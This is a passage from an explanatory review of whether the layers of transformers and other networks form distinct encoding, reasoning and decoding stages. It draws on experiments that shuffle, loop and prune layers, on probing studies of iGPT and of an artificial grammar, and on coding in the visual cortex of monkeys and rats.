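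## Can middle layers be skipped, reordered or repeated?

If a network's middle layers all read and write the same code, the output of any of them is a valid input for any other. The network should then keep working if the order of these layers changes. Running some of them twice might improve its answers, since the second pass would start from a better estimate in the same code. Reordering or repeating the first and last layers should do more harm, because they also handle the input and output formats.

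Tolerance of these changes is weaker evidence for distinct stages than a gain from repeating layers. If a layer adds almost nothing to the residual stream, deleting, moving or repeating it will barely change the output, whatever code the layer uses. Redundancy can't explain a gain as easily, because repeating a layer that does nothing wouldn't improve the output. But the gain might come from the extra computation. Ruling that out requires adding the same amount of computation elsewhere in the network and finding that it helps less.

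### Shuffled and parallel layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun and colleagues kept the first and last few layers of Llama 2 7B and BERT in place and rearranged the layers between them. Performance fell gradually as they rearranged more layers, even when they reversed the order. A random order did less damage than a reversed one. They suggest this is because a random order keeps some layers in their original sequence. On average, a shuffle leaves half of all pairs of layers in the right order, while a reversal leaves none. The order therefore matters somewhat, but much less than it would if each layer needed exactly the output of the one before.

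In another experiment, the middle layers ran in parallel. Each received the same early vector, and the last layers received the average of their outputs. This worked better than skipping the middle layers but worse than reversing them. Performance declined gradually except on the GSM8K maths problems, where it dropped sharply. Middle layers running in parallel can't use each other's results. If a problem requires multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the layer that does the addition needs the product first. Averaging also weakens each layer's update. Ten layers in sequence add ten full updates to the stream, but the average of their outputs contains only a tenth of each, which may explain part of the drop on GSM8K.

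When Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the central one, performance degraded severely. This result separates sharing a code from doing the same work, which the word "stage" can conflate. The middle layers can share a code, which would explain why they tolerate being reordered, and still do different work.

Pruning, which permanently removes layers to make a model smaller, gives similar results. Shao and colleagues cite *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* and *ShortGPT* as showing that removing later middle layers does less damage than removing earlier layers. The measured damage depends on the test, though, because a pruned model can keep most of its next-token accuracy and still fail at maths.

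Shao and colleagues' own low-precision test shows a difference of this kind on LogicalDeduction, a set of logic puzzles. Llama scored 48.9% when they degraded the "idle" reasoning layers and 43.2% when they degraded the "active" ones, a larger gap than on ProofWriter. But the active block again contained many more layers than the idle one.

### Copying layers in a finished model

David Noel Ng, who blogs as dnhkng, tested whether repeating layers helps. In 2024 he made Qwen2-72B run a block of seven middle layers twice, without changing any weights, and reports that the modified model took first place on a public leaderboard of open models. He had chosen the block using small tests of arithmetic and emotional judgement, not the leaderboard's benchmarks. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), he ran the search again on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Ng has published his code, but his posts have not been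 peer reviewed.

For every possible pair of start and end layers, he ran the layers between them twice and recorded how the model's scores changed on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 social scenarios. Repeating the best block, layers 24 to 34, raised the arithmetic score by 0.12 from 0.88 and the social score by 0.09 from 0.74. Repeating blocks near either end of the network lowered the scores.

That last result controls for the amount of computation. A copied block of a given length adds the same amount wherever it is, so extra computation alone can't explain why the middle was better. The best location is less certain, because Lad and colleagues had improved benchmark scores by repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth, whereas Ng's best block lies at about 38–55%.

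Sixteen questions are few for choosing among some two thousand blocks, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Ng therefore re-tested 397 candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios. They included combinations of several blocks, some of which he had found by training a separate model to predict which arrangements would work. Only four candidates had no rival that was both smaller and better, and all four were single blocks from the middle:

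| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Arithmetic gain | Emotional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

The arithmetic gains are much smaller than 0.12. The emotional gains held up, but they are hard to reconcile with an earlier sweep on the 16 scenarios. In that sweep, Ng repeated each layer on its own, between two and eight times, and none of these changes raised the score by more than 0.013. On the larger set, repeating layer 33 once raised it by seven times that. Sixteen scenarios may be too few to show the effect, or the unmodified model's score on the larger set may have been too low. A low baseline would also explain why adding one layer and adding eight seem to help almost equally.

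Ng reads the results as evidence that the middle layers form circuits, groups of layers that have to run as a whole. In his first post, he argued that repeating a single layer almost never helps because it repeats only one step of a multi-step process. But if the new figures are right, repeating a single layer provides about 94% of the emotional gain from repeating the eight-layer block. This looks more like one layer making a useful correction twice than a group of layers carrying out several steps.

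Ng also argues that the blocks worth copying lie where the model's internal representation doesn't depend on language. To show this, he compared the vectors for four inputs: a scientific fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. At each layer, he subtracted the mean of the four vectors from each one and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. Between about layers 10 and 50, translations had similar vectors, while sentences in the same language had negative similarity. Ng takes this to mean that the model actively separates content from language.

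The negative values are partly an artefact of subtracting the mean, which forces the four vectors to sum to zero. If the vectors are equally long, their six pairwise similarities must then average −1/3, so when the translations are similar, other pairs have to be negative. The overlap with the best blocks is also weak evidence, because layers 10 to 50 make up nearly two thirds of the network and almost any block from the middle would fall within that range.

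### Models with a loop in the middle

A developer can also build the three parts into the architecture. Huginn-0125, the model in *Scaling up test-time compute with latent reasoning* (Geiping and colleagues, 2025), has entry layers, a middle block that runs many times, and exit layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the middle block starts from a random vector and, on every pass, combines its own previous output with the output of the entry layers. Repeating the block lets the model use more computation on a question without having more weights. *Encode, Think, Decode* (Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda, 2025) adds looping to a model that has already been trained.

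Designers choose which layers to loop, so the success of a looped design doesn't show that ordinary models have three stages. A looped model could also beat the original it was made from just because it performs more computation. A smaller gain from looping an equally long block elsewhere, with the same training, would show that the choice of layers matters.

Blayney and colleagues studied what happens inside the loop by running 256 GSM8K questions through four models: Huginn-0125, Ouro 1.4B, Parcae 770M and a Llama model that other researchers had converted. In all but Ouro, further passes through the block soon left the vectors almost unchanged.

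The layers inside a settled block still do something on each pass. Suppose the block consists of layers B₁, B₂ and B₃, and the vector x returns to itself:

B₃(B₂(B₁(x))) = x

Let y = B₁(x) be the vector between the first and second layers. A full round starting from y gives B₁(B₃(B₂(y))) = B₁(x) = y. Each point in the loop therefore has its own fixed vector, and the model cycles through them. Since each layer receives the same input on every pass, its attention pattern also stops changing.

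To compare these cycles with ordinary models, the researchers measured how widely attention spreads. Their mixing score is the entropy of each token's attention divided by the highest possible entropy, so it is 0 when a token attends to only one other token and 1 when it attends equally to every token before it. They also trained linear probes on each layer to answer school science questions, and applied the logit lens.

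Ouro is the most informative case, because its developers trained it from scratch with no entry or exit layers outside the loop. Each pass through the loop had a mixing profile like that of an entire Llama model. In later passes, the logit lens became less accurate in the early layers and more accurate again towards the end, apparently because the early layers converted the vector out of the next-token format and the late layers converted it back.

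This counts against part of the original prediction. Layers that encode and decode can run repeatedly if the model has learned to convert between their formats. Repeating the first and last layers of an ordinary model works badly because the model wasn't trained for it, so that failure is little evidence of whether encoding and decoding can be part of a loop.

Results for the other models were more mixed. In the converted Llama, the entry and exit layers kept the first and last stages, and the looped block repeated the middle ones, but the model inherited this arrangement with its weights. Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with only one pass, although both differed from older language models. Huginn-0125 resembled no ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues knew of. They attribute this to a normalization step at every layer, which prevents massive activations. As evidence, they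 report that an ordinary model's mixing profile also changed when they removed the MLP block that produces its massive activation.

None of this shows that looping will keep improving an answer. Whether the vectors settle depends largely on how much of the previous state each pass keeps. In a simplified version with a single number, each pass computes

x_new = ρ · x_old + e

where e is the repeated input. With e = 1 and ρ = 0.5, starting from 0, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With ρ = 1, they are 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. Real models add nonlinear terms, so Blayney and colleagues tested the idea by training small Parcae models with different values of ρ. Training used about 8 passes on average and never more than 16. When they then ran up to 128 passes, the model with ρ = 0.25 kept its mixing profile and its prediction error, while with ρ = 1 the profile drifted and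 the error rose. Ouro's profile also drifted beyond its trained number of passes, and its accuracy is known to fall there.

Stable models avoid this decline, but once their vectors have settled, further passes barely change them. In Huginn-0125, the accuracy of the linear probes rose sharply over roughly the first ten passes and then levelled off. This looks like iterative refinement from one pass to the next, even though the layers within each pass do different things.

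### One layer run six times

A direct way to test whether layers need separate functions is to replace them all with one. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) did this with models for tabular data in *Is One Layer Enough?*. Such a model receives a table in which only some rows have labels, such as whether a patient has a disease, and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

Researchers altered the layers of six existing models and tested the altered models on up to 49 classification tasks. Skipping an early layer harmed performance the most, while skipping a middle or late layer did little harm. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the models. But swapping layers did more harm than it does in language models, so a model can have redundant layers whose order still matters.

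Balef and colleagues also trained a separate decoder for each layer, so they could track performance through the layers after a skipped one. Performance often dropped at the next layer and then recovered over the following ones. The later layers were making up for the missing one, which suggests that they can do some of the same work. When the first layer was skipped, performance generally didn't recover.

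Two of the six models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, process the table more thoroughly before the main layers begin, and they depended less on their early layers. A larger model in the same family as LimiX-2M lacks that preprocessing and depended more on its early layers. Balef and colleagues conclude that the early layers mainly convert the input into a format that the rest of the network can use. This is some of the better evidence for an encoding step, because the early layers seem to matter less when preprocessing has already done the conversion. However, the comparison is between finished models that also differ in other ways.

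The main test was to train and compare three small models: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one with a single layer that ran up to six times. The looped model needs as much computation as the six-layer model but has only as many weights as the single-layer one. It performed almost identically to the six-layer model, and the single-layer model without a loop was clearly worse.

The gain from looping here came from extra computation, and using six separately trained layers added almost nothing to it. Balef and colleagues conclude that depth in these models mainly repeats a computation. The result shows that stages, if there are any, don't require layers with different weights. Stages are still possible, because one set of weights can do different things to different inputs, and the vector entering the sixth pass differs from the one entering the first. However, the models were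 small and performed worse than the best tabular models, so larger ones may benefit more from specialized layers.

### Training only one stage

If stages do separate jobs, training only the stage that limits a model should also improve it. Shao and colleagues' method, LIFT, adds a reverse version of their low-precision test, in which only one stage stays in high precision. It then trains the stage with the largest difference between its two test scores. LIFT adds no computation when the model answers a question, but it changes how many parameters the training can adjust.

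The researchers compared LIFT with training all the layers and with AdaLoRA, a method that spreads the same number of trainable parameters as LIFT over the whole network. All three add small trainable matrices to the model and leave its original weights fixed. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent correct with the spread over four runs, were:

| Task | Layers LIFT trained | LIFT | All layers | AdaLoRA |
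|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 2–19 | 57.7 ± 0.4 | 56.1 ± 2.0 | 47.8 ± 0.5 |
| FOLIO | 2–19 | 58.2 ± 2.4 | 52.1 ± 1.7 | 57.1 ± 2.2 |
| LogicalDeduction | 2–21 | 53.6 ± 2.5 | 53.3 ± 1.9 | 49.4 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 0–1 | 74.0 ± 1.0 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 72.4 ± 1.1 |

On ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction, LIFT's advantage over training every layer is within the spread. LIFT trained more than half of the 32 layers on these tasks, so it was not very selective. Its advantage is larger on FOLIO and GSM8K, but AdaLoRA obtained most of it without choosing a stage. On those two tasks, limiting the number of trainable parameters may therefore matter more than choosing where they are. AdaLoRA is an imperfect control, because it also trains in a different way and did badly on ProofWriter. Shao and colleagues also tried training other regions, which is the more relevant comparison, and report that the results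 support their choice of layers.

The most surprising result is on GSM8K, where training only the first two layers raised accuracy from 50% to 74%, although one would expect maths to depend on the reasoning layers. The researchers think Llama's main difficulty is turning the written problem into an abstract one. Their diagnostic results were far from clear, however. Degrading the active reasoning layers hurt slightly more than degrading the first two, and protecting the first two helped about as much as protecting the last stage (63.4% and 63.3%), with spreads of up to 2.5 points. A bottleneck in the reasoning layers would also have fit the stage account, so finding one at the start doesn't test it.

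In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, LIFT selected 23 of the 28 layers for GSM8K. Every method lowered the model's accuracy on the task, from 78.9% to 75.8% with LIFT and to 77.5% with AdaLoRA.

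## Do the stages depend on the task and the architecture?

Most of the evidence for a decoding stage comes from language models, which have to end by choosing a token. A network with a different kind of output may not need such a stage. When researchers train the same architecture on a different task, the stages should change if they depend on the task and stay the same if they depend on the architecture.

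### What the last layers have to produce

An image classifier can discard everything about a photograph except the information needed to identify its category. Its output layer is linear, so the only decoding left at that point is one matrix multiplication, and the classifier can be accurate only if the categories are already linearly separable in the layer before. A linear probe for those categories must therefore be accurate on that earlier layer in any good classifier.

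An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input. If its middle layers replace the pixels with a more abstract description, its later layers must turn that description back into pixels. Designers usually make the middle layers narrow because a network whose layers were all wide enough could pass the pixels through unchanged.

A next-token predictor has to predict in the same vocabulary as its input, but it can't copy the answer because its input stops before the token it must predict. A decoding stage is therefore more likely in autoencoders and next-token predictors than in classifiers. The task doesn't guarantee one, though, since a predictor could instead raise the right token's score a little at every layer.

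### An image model trained like a language model

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) trained iGPT, a transformer nearly identical to the language model GPT-2, on images. They shrank each photograph to as little as 32 by 32 pixels, reduced its colours to 512, and laid the pixels out row by row, so that each pixel became a token. The model learned to predict the next pixel without seeing any labels. The researchers then averaged each layer's vectors over all positions and trained a linear probe on each average to classify the object in the picture.

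In the 48-layer version of iGPT, the probe's accuracy rose until about the middle layer and then fell. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 96.3% at the best layer and 2.4 points lower at the final layer. In supervised classifiers, by contrast, accuracy tends to rise until the second-to-last layer. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that iGPT first gathers context into a description of the whole image and then uses it to predict the next pixel.

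Later work found a similar pattern. *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021) reports a peak in the middle and a decline in the last few blocks for a model that predicts image tokens, each representing more than one pixel. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) found that the best layers in its next-pixel models were generally in the middle or somewhat later, such as layer 16 of 36. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) probed several vision models for categories of texture at three depths. Accuracy was highest at the middle depth in iGPT and at the last depth in the others. The paper attributes this difference to iGPT being an autoencoder, although that term only loosely describes a model that predicts the next pixel.

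These comparisons are less direct than they look, because the probe tests a classifier on the task it was trained for but tests iGPT on a different one. A probe for the colour of the next pixel would presumably do best at the end of iGPT, while a probe for the colour of a given pixel would get worse with depth in a classifier. The results show that late layers serve the training task, but as with the probes for word properties, they don't show whether those layers convert the earlier code or only obscure it.

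iGPT's late layers can help with classification when the whole network is fine-tuned for it. Chen and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights for classification, attaching the classifier either to the best middle layer or to the end. The model learned faster with the classifier in the middle but eventually performed better with it at the end. Fine-tuning also worked better when the model had to keep predicting pixels at the same time, with both outputs computed from the final layer. So predicting pixels doesn't seem to force a network to make categories hard to read at the end.

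### Encoder-only and decoder-only models

Chen and colleagues made an image version of the comparison between encoder-only language models, such as BERT, and decoder-only ones. They trained the same network either to predict the next pixel or to fill in masked pixels. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe was less accurate at every layer of the masked model, and on the larger ImageNet set the masked model's best layer was 6 points worse. After fine-tuning, the gap nearly disappeared, with the masked model scoring 98.6% against 99.0% on CIFAR-10 and 66.5% against 66.3% on ImageNet. This suggests that the training task affects how easily a probe can read the categories, even with size and depth held constant. But the masked model could also attend in both directions, so the task wasn't the only difference.

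For text, the closest evidence comes from Tikhomirova and Wulff, who probed models for properties of words. Probe scores fell less near the output in encoders than in decoders. The last fifth of the layers contained about 7% of the encoders' peaks, compared with under 1% of the decoders'. The encoders' share depends heavily on the scoring, rising to 30% without the correction for shuffled values. The encoders were also much smaller, with 0.3 to 0.6 billion parameters compared with 14 to 32 billion for the decoders. Several decoders had profiles as flat as those of encoders, and Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that how widely a property spreads across the layers depends more on the individual model than on its type.

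The training objective could plausibly explain the difference between masked and decoder-only models. Masked training typically counts errors only at the masked positions, so the vector for an unmasked word can keep describing that word up to the last layer. In a decoder-only model, every position has to predict the next token. Comparing masked and decoder-only text models with the same size, depth and training data would show whether this is the cause.

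### A grammar with known hidden structure

Nobody knows exactly which hidden variables a model should compute for real text. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used an artificial language for which these variables are known.

The language has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level, with the words at the bottom. Each symbol can expand into any of 2 pairs or 16 triples of symbols from the level below. Parley chose these pairs and triples at random, but never gave the same one to two different symbols. To generate a sentence, one picks a top symbol and expands every symbol three times in succession, choosing pairs and triples equally often. Sentences have 8 to 27 words and 1,872 possible tree shapes. The network sees every word except the last, which it has to predict.

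The task is difficult because the grouping of the words is hidden, and the last two words of a real triple have a one-in-four chance of also being a valid pair. The inside–outside algorithm resolves such cases and makes the best possible prediction given the rules. Its inside pass works upwards from the words to compute how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of the sentence. Its outside pass then works downwards, using the rest of the sentence to determine which of those symbols fit.

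A four-word sentence is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a grammar has these rules, with a probability of 1/2 for each option:

| Symbol | Can become |
|---|---|
| Sentence | singular subject + singular predicate, or plural subject + plural predicate |
| Singular subject | "the dog" or "the cat" |
| Plural subject | "the dogs" or "the cats" |
| Singular predicate | "often barks" or "often sleeps" |
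| Plural predicate | "often bark" or "often sleep" |

The prompt is "the dogs often", with the last word missing. Given only "often", all four verbs are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits.

The inside pass starts with the first two words. A plural subject produces "the dogs" with probability 1/2, and a singular subject never does. The second half of the sentence fits both kinds of predicate equally well, because its verb is missing.

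The outside pass then uses the first half. The weight of a plural predicate is the probability of the plural sentence rule times the inside probability of the subject, or 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The weight of a singular predicate is 1/2 × 0 = 0. One level down, "bark" and "sleep" each get 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the singular verbs get 0. Dividing by the total of 1/4 gives "bark" and "sleep" a probability of 1/2 each, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

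With two levels of rules, four words can only divide into two pairs, but five words can divide into a pair followed by a triple or a triple followed by a pair. For five words, the inside pass has to keep both possibilities, and the outside pass rules out a grouping that no higher rule can complete.

### How the two halves appear during training

Parley trained transformers with 6 and 12 layers on sentences of all shapes, then tested them on sentences made only of triples. The error fell in steps, each close to a value that Parley could calculate in advance:

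| Stage of training | What the network uses | Uncertainty about the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing | 3 bits |
| 1a | The two preceding words | About 1.75 bits |
| 1b | Also the hidden symbol above the previous triple | About 1 bit |
| 2 | Two levels of rules | About 0.5 bits |
| 3 | All three levels | About 0.4 bits |

At stage 1a, the network can't distinguish sentences that end in a pair from those that end in a triple. A final triple is much more likely when the group before it is also a triple, so recognizing that earlier triple reduces the error. At each later stage, linear probes showed that the network had begun to represent the deeper hidden symbol needed for the next improvement.

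The layers' roles also changed during training. While the network still relied on neighbouring words, a probe for the missing word stopped improving after the first few layers. By the end of training, probes could read the deepest hidden symbol they tested from about the middle layer onwards, and the prediction of the missing word kept improving through the second half of the layers. The hidden symbol stayed readable in the late layers, unlike the object categories in iGPT. This may be because only the last position had to produce a word, so the positions that held the symbol did not have to change format.

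A 3-layer network trained only on sentences made of triples was organized differently. The best prediction using one level of rules was readable after the first layer, the best using two levels after the second, and so on. This suggests that uncertainty about the grouping produces the two halves, but the networks being compared differ in depth as well as training data. Parley couldn't get a 3-layer network to master sentences of all shapes. A 6-layer network trained only on triples would be a fairer comparison. The evidence also comes entirely from probes, so nobody has yet shown that changing the hidden symbol in the middle layers changes the predicted word.

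The artificial language leaves out much of what real language models must learn. Its words have no meaning, and its rules are all equally common within each type, whereas real words vary enormously in frequency. Every word lies three levels below the top, and no phrase can contain another of its own kind, whereas an English clause can contain another clause. At the settings Parley used, a full sentence almost always has only one possible tree, while "I saw him with the binoculars" is ambiguous even to someone who knows English. The model shows that a prediction task can produce an encoding half and a decoding half without any of these features, though the halves in real language models may have other causes.

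### Does sparse rate reduction predict stages?

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, offer a theory of what transformer layers do that makes almost the opposite prediction. It starts from the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits one needs to store a set of token vectors to a given precision:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d / Nε²) Z Zᵀ)

Here Z contains N vectors with d components each, and ε sets the allowed error. Each independent direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + s) bits, where s is its variance relative to the allowed error. Reducing s from 15 to 3, for example, lowers the cost from 2 bits to 1. The network's aim is to maximize

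R(Z) − R_c(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

R_c is the total space needed to store the tokens after projecting them onto each of several low-dimensional subspaces, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. The ideal code is therefore spread out overall, compact within each subspace, and sparse.

Yu and colleagues derived a transformer-like network, CRATE, in which each layer takes two small steps towards this aim. An attention step lowers R_c, and a step resembling an MLP block makes the vectors sparser. The layers have different weights because the vectors they receive are arranged differently, but they all do the same job. The theory therefore predicts a steady trend across depth and gives no reason for a boundary between stages. In a CRATE trained to classify photographs, compression and sparsity mostly improved from layer to layer, except that sparsity fell in the last layer, which the researchers attribute to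 the classifier attached to it. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states the result more strongly, saying that each layer "consistently decreases" both measures.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a mistake in the reasoning behind the attention step. R_c is a sum of logarithms, and near x = 1 each is approximately

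ln x ≈ (x − 1) − (x − 1)²/2

The derivation drops the first term, and lowering the remaining term means making x larger, which raises the logarithm. If x goes from 1.5 to 2, the remaining term falls from −0.125 to −0.5, but ln x rises from 0.41 to 0.69. In a simplified network with only attention steps, R_c did increase with depth. In complete CRATE models with random weights, the combined objective improved over roughly the first nine layers and then got worse. Training made the objective worse at almost every layer, even as the models learned their task. The reversal after about nine layers was present before training, so it can't be a learned stage.

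Even if the derivation were sound, the theory couldn't explain why iGPT and a classifier differ. An extended version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) describes the account as largely independent of the task and the training loss, and it constructs the decoder separately. A network that joined this decoder to a CRATE encoder would have two stages only because its designers built them in. CRATE was also built to compress and sparsify, so measurements of it are weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

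### Separating the task from the architecture

The training task best explains where the most useful features lie. Residual connections can't explain why iGPT's most useful features peak in its middle layers, because ordinary vision transformers have these connections too, and the probes for texture found no such peak in the other models. Residual connections better explain why neighbouring layers are similar and why deleting one does little harm.

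Normalization affects other measurements, such as the number of dead neurons in OPT and the presence of massive activations, which Huginn-0125 lacks. Patterns that depend on these measurements can therefore appear or disappear even when the task stays the same.

Extra depth can lengthen the stages. Parley's 6-layer and 12-layer networks learned almost equally well, so six layers were enough, yet the deepest hidden symbol became readable around the middle of both. The 12-layer network had spread both halves of the computation over more layers instead of finishing early. Image classifiers seem to use extra depth differently. In the tunnel effect, the extra layers mostly compress features that a linear classifier can already separate. The middle layers of a classifier may therefore add little, while those of a next-token predictor may have only just computed the information needed to start predicting.

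## How does the neural code change along sensory cortex?

Like the networks discussed so far, the visual cortex of mammals passes signals through a series of stages, but no engineer chose its task or architecture. Researchers have measured sparsity, dimension and information in several of its areas. If these quantities change along the cortex as they do along an image classifier, the changes may have more to do with recognizing objects than with how engineers build networks.

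### The visual pathway in monkeys and rats

In primates, signals from the retina pass through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), and then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reviews the evidence that object recognition depends mainly on this route, called the ventral visual stream. Each area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before. About 100 milliseconds after an image reaches the eye, much of IT is firing in a pattern that depends on the image.

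Neuroscientists can distinguish the areas by their connections, structure and maps of the visual field. V1, V2 and V4 each have a nearly complete map, whereas IT has a crude one towards the back and apparently none further forward. Lesions early in the pathway cause blindness in part of the visual field, while lesions in IT can impair the ability to tell complex objects apart, although some studies found no such deficit. The selective deficits after IT lesions are more informative than the blindness, which reveals little about what V1 computes because every later area depends on V1's signals, much as deleting a language model's first layer disrupts everything after it.

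Rats have a series of areas beside V1, called LM, LI and LL, which *Do rats see like we see?* (Rust, 2017) describes as a hierarchy like that of primates. Rat vision is much less advanced than primate vision, but researchers can record from V1 and all three areas while showing the same images. *Prune and distill* points out that most monkey studies cover no more than two areas.

### Barlow's proposal and his revision of it

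Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, asked what sensory relays are for. He used "relay" to mean any place where one set of neurons passes signals to another, even at the highest levels of the brain. He suggested that relays might detect patterns that matter to the animal, as a frog's eye seems to detect possible prey, or that they might let other parts of the brain control which signals get through. Most of the paper is about a third idea, that relays re-code messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information.

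Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. If a bundle of nerve fibres could carry 10 bits per message but carries only 6, its redundancy is 0.4. Under Barlow's simplifying assumptions, a relay can reduce redundancy only by using fewer nerve impulses on average, so it should encode the most common inputs with the fewest impulses.

His example has two fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two, X and Y, leaving it. B rarely fires without A. With some illustrative frequencies, the code looks like this:

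| Input | Times per 100 intervals | Output | Impulses in | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | Y only | 20 | 10 |
| A only | 9 | X only | 9 | 9 |
| B only | 1 | X and Y | 1 | 2 |

The relay sends 21 impulses instead of 30, and the input can still be recovered exactly. X now fires whenever A and B differ. The relay has therefore made a relationship between its inputs easier to read, as the earlier layer did by multiplying a and b.

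Barlow suggested that successive relays could reduce redundancy, first in small parts of the input and then in larger combinations, without control from higher levels. The nervous system eventually has to send the result to every part that needs it, which he compared to printing and distributing a newspaper after editing it. This step increases redundancy again. It is the closest thing to decoding in his account, although copying a message to many places need not change its format.

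Forty years later, Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, concluded that he had overemphasized compression. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, but V1 alone has roughly a billion neurons. V1 can therefore probably carry more information than the optic nerves, but it can't gain information about the image, so redundancy must increase. Barlow had once hoped to avoid this conclusion by assuming that most cortical neurons hardly ever fire, but recordings from animals without anaesthesia showed higher firing rates.

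Compression would also make learning harder. To learn how often something happens, the brain has to count it, which is easiest if some neurons respond to that thing and little else. Ten on-off neurons can distinguish 1,024 situations, but in a simple model analysed by Barlow and Gardner-Medwin, counting each situation reliably took about as many neurons as there were situations. Barlow concluded that coding should make hidden regularities explicit instead of removing them.

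### Untangling objects from their position, size and lighting

An object produces a different pattern on the retina whenever it moves, turns or is lit differently. The neural response vectors that one object can produce form a surface. In the retina, the surfaces for different objects are tangled together like crumpled sheets of paper, so no weighted sum of the responses can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox (2007) called this problem object tangling in *Untangling invariant object recognition*. DiCarlo and colleagues later argued that the ventral stream gradually flattens the surfaces and pulls them apart. They stressed that this changes only the format of the information.

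A ring of four light detectors shows how untangling can work. Each image lights two detectors, which are either neighbours (four possible pairs) or opposite each other (two pairs). Every detector is on in half of the images of each kind, so any weighted sum of the detectors has the same average for both kinds, and no threshold on that sum can separate them. The two kinds become separable if the next layer has one unit for each of the six pairs, which fires only when both of its detectors are on. A further unit can then recognize neighbours anywhere on the ring by firing when any of the four neighbouring-pair units fires.

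The units for specific pairs add selectivity, and the unit that pools them adds tolerance to changes in position. Many models of the ventral stream alternate these two operations, an idea that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 work on V1.

The evidence from IT fits this account. Weighted sums of the responses of a few hundred IT neurons can identify objects despite moderate changes in position, size and background, and they do so better than sums from earlier areas. A different weighted sum of the same responses can also indicate where the object is, so untangling involves more than filtering out irrelevant detail.

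DiCarlo and colleagues speculate that every patch of cortex along the ventral stream serves the same function, which is to untangle objects as well as its limited inputs allow. They compare the stream to an assembly line in which each worker does a small part of the job. If they are right, V4 and IT could be separate anatomical areas without being separate stages, because IT would continue what V4 was doing. That process would resemble iterative refinement more than encoding followed by re-coding. Their idea remains a hypothesis, and when they proposed it, nobody had established which algorithm the ventral stream uses.

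### The code changes while sparseness stays the same

Selectivity makes responses sparser, while tolerance makes them less sparse. In the ring, each detector responds to three of the six images, but each pair unit responds to only one. Pooling the pair units gives one unit that responds to all four neighbouring pairs and another that responds to both opposite pairs, so the average is again three images per unit.

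*Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness* (DiCarlo and Rust, 2012) found a similar balance in rhesus monkeys. Neurons in IT were more selective for combinations of visual features than neurons in V4, and also more tolerant of changes in the position and size of those features. Yet the two areas had nearly the same sparseness. In both, the average neuron fired at more than half of its highest observed rate for about 10% of natural images. Within each area, more selective neurons tended to be sparser and more tolerant neurons less sparse, as expected if the two properties offset each other. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites earlier work in which sparseness did not increase from V1 to V4 either.

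Sparsity tended to increase with depth in AlexNet and VGG11, but those measurements are not directly comparable with the ones from monkeys. Liu and colleagues measured how unevenly the units in a layer respond to one category, whereas DiCarlo and Rust measured how many images one neuron responds to. Testing whether cortex and networks differ would require computing the same index for both, using the same images. The monkey result still shows that constant sparsity across stages doesn't rule out a change in function, because V4 and IT have the same average sparseness but measurably different codes.

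### Dimension rises and then falls in rats

The rat recordings come from *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues, 2017). Anaesthetized rats saw ten objects in 38 views each, which differed in position, size, rotation and other properties. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore and colleagues averaged each unit's spike count over repeated presentations, which gave 380 response vectors for each area. They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of each set with TwoNN.

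| Area | Units recorded | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 228 | Lowest |
| LM | 131 | Intermediate |
| LI | 260 | Highest |
| LL | 152 | Intermediate |

Recording more units from an area could by itself have raised that area's estimate. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with the same number of units from each area and extrapolated the results to larger populations. The ranking of the areas remained stable.

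Muratore and colleagues attribute the rise to the cortex discarding information about brightness and contrast. Tafazoli and colleagues had found that this kind of information drops sharply along the same areas. Removing a dominant source of variation can raise the estimated dimension, as in the earlier brightness example. But this loss of information can't explain why the estimate falls again from LI to LL. For image classifiers, Muratore and colleagues suggest that the fall comes from reformatting the data for classification.

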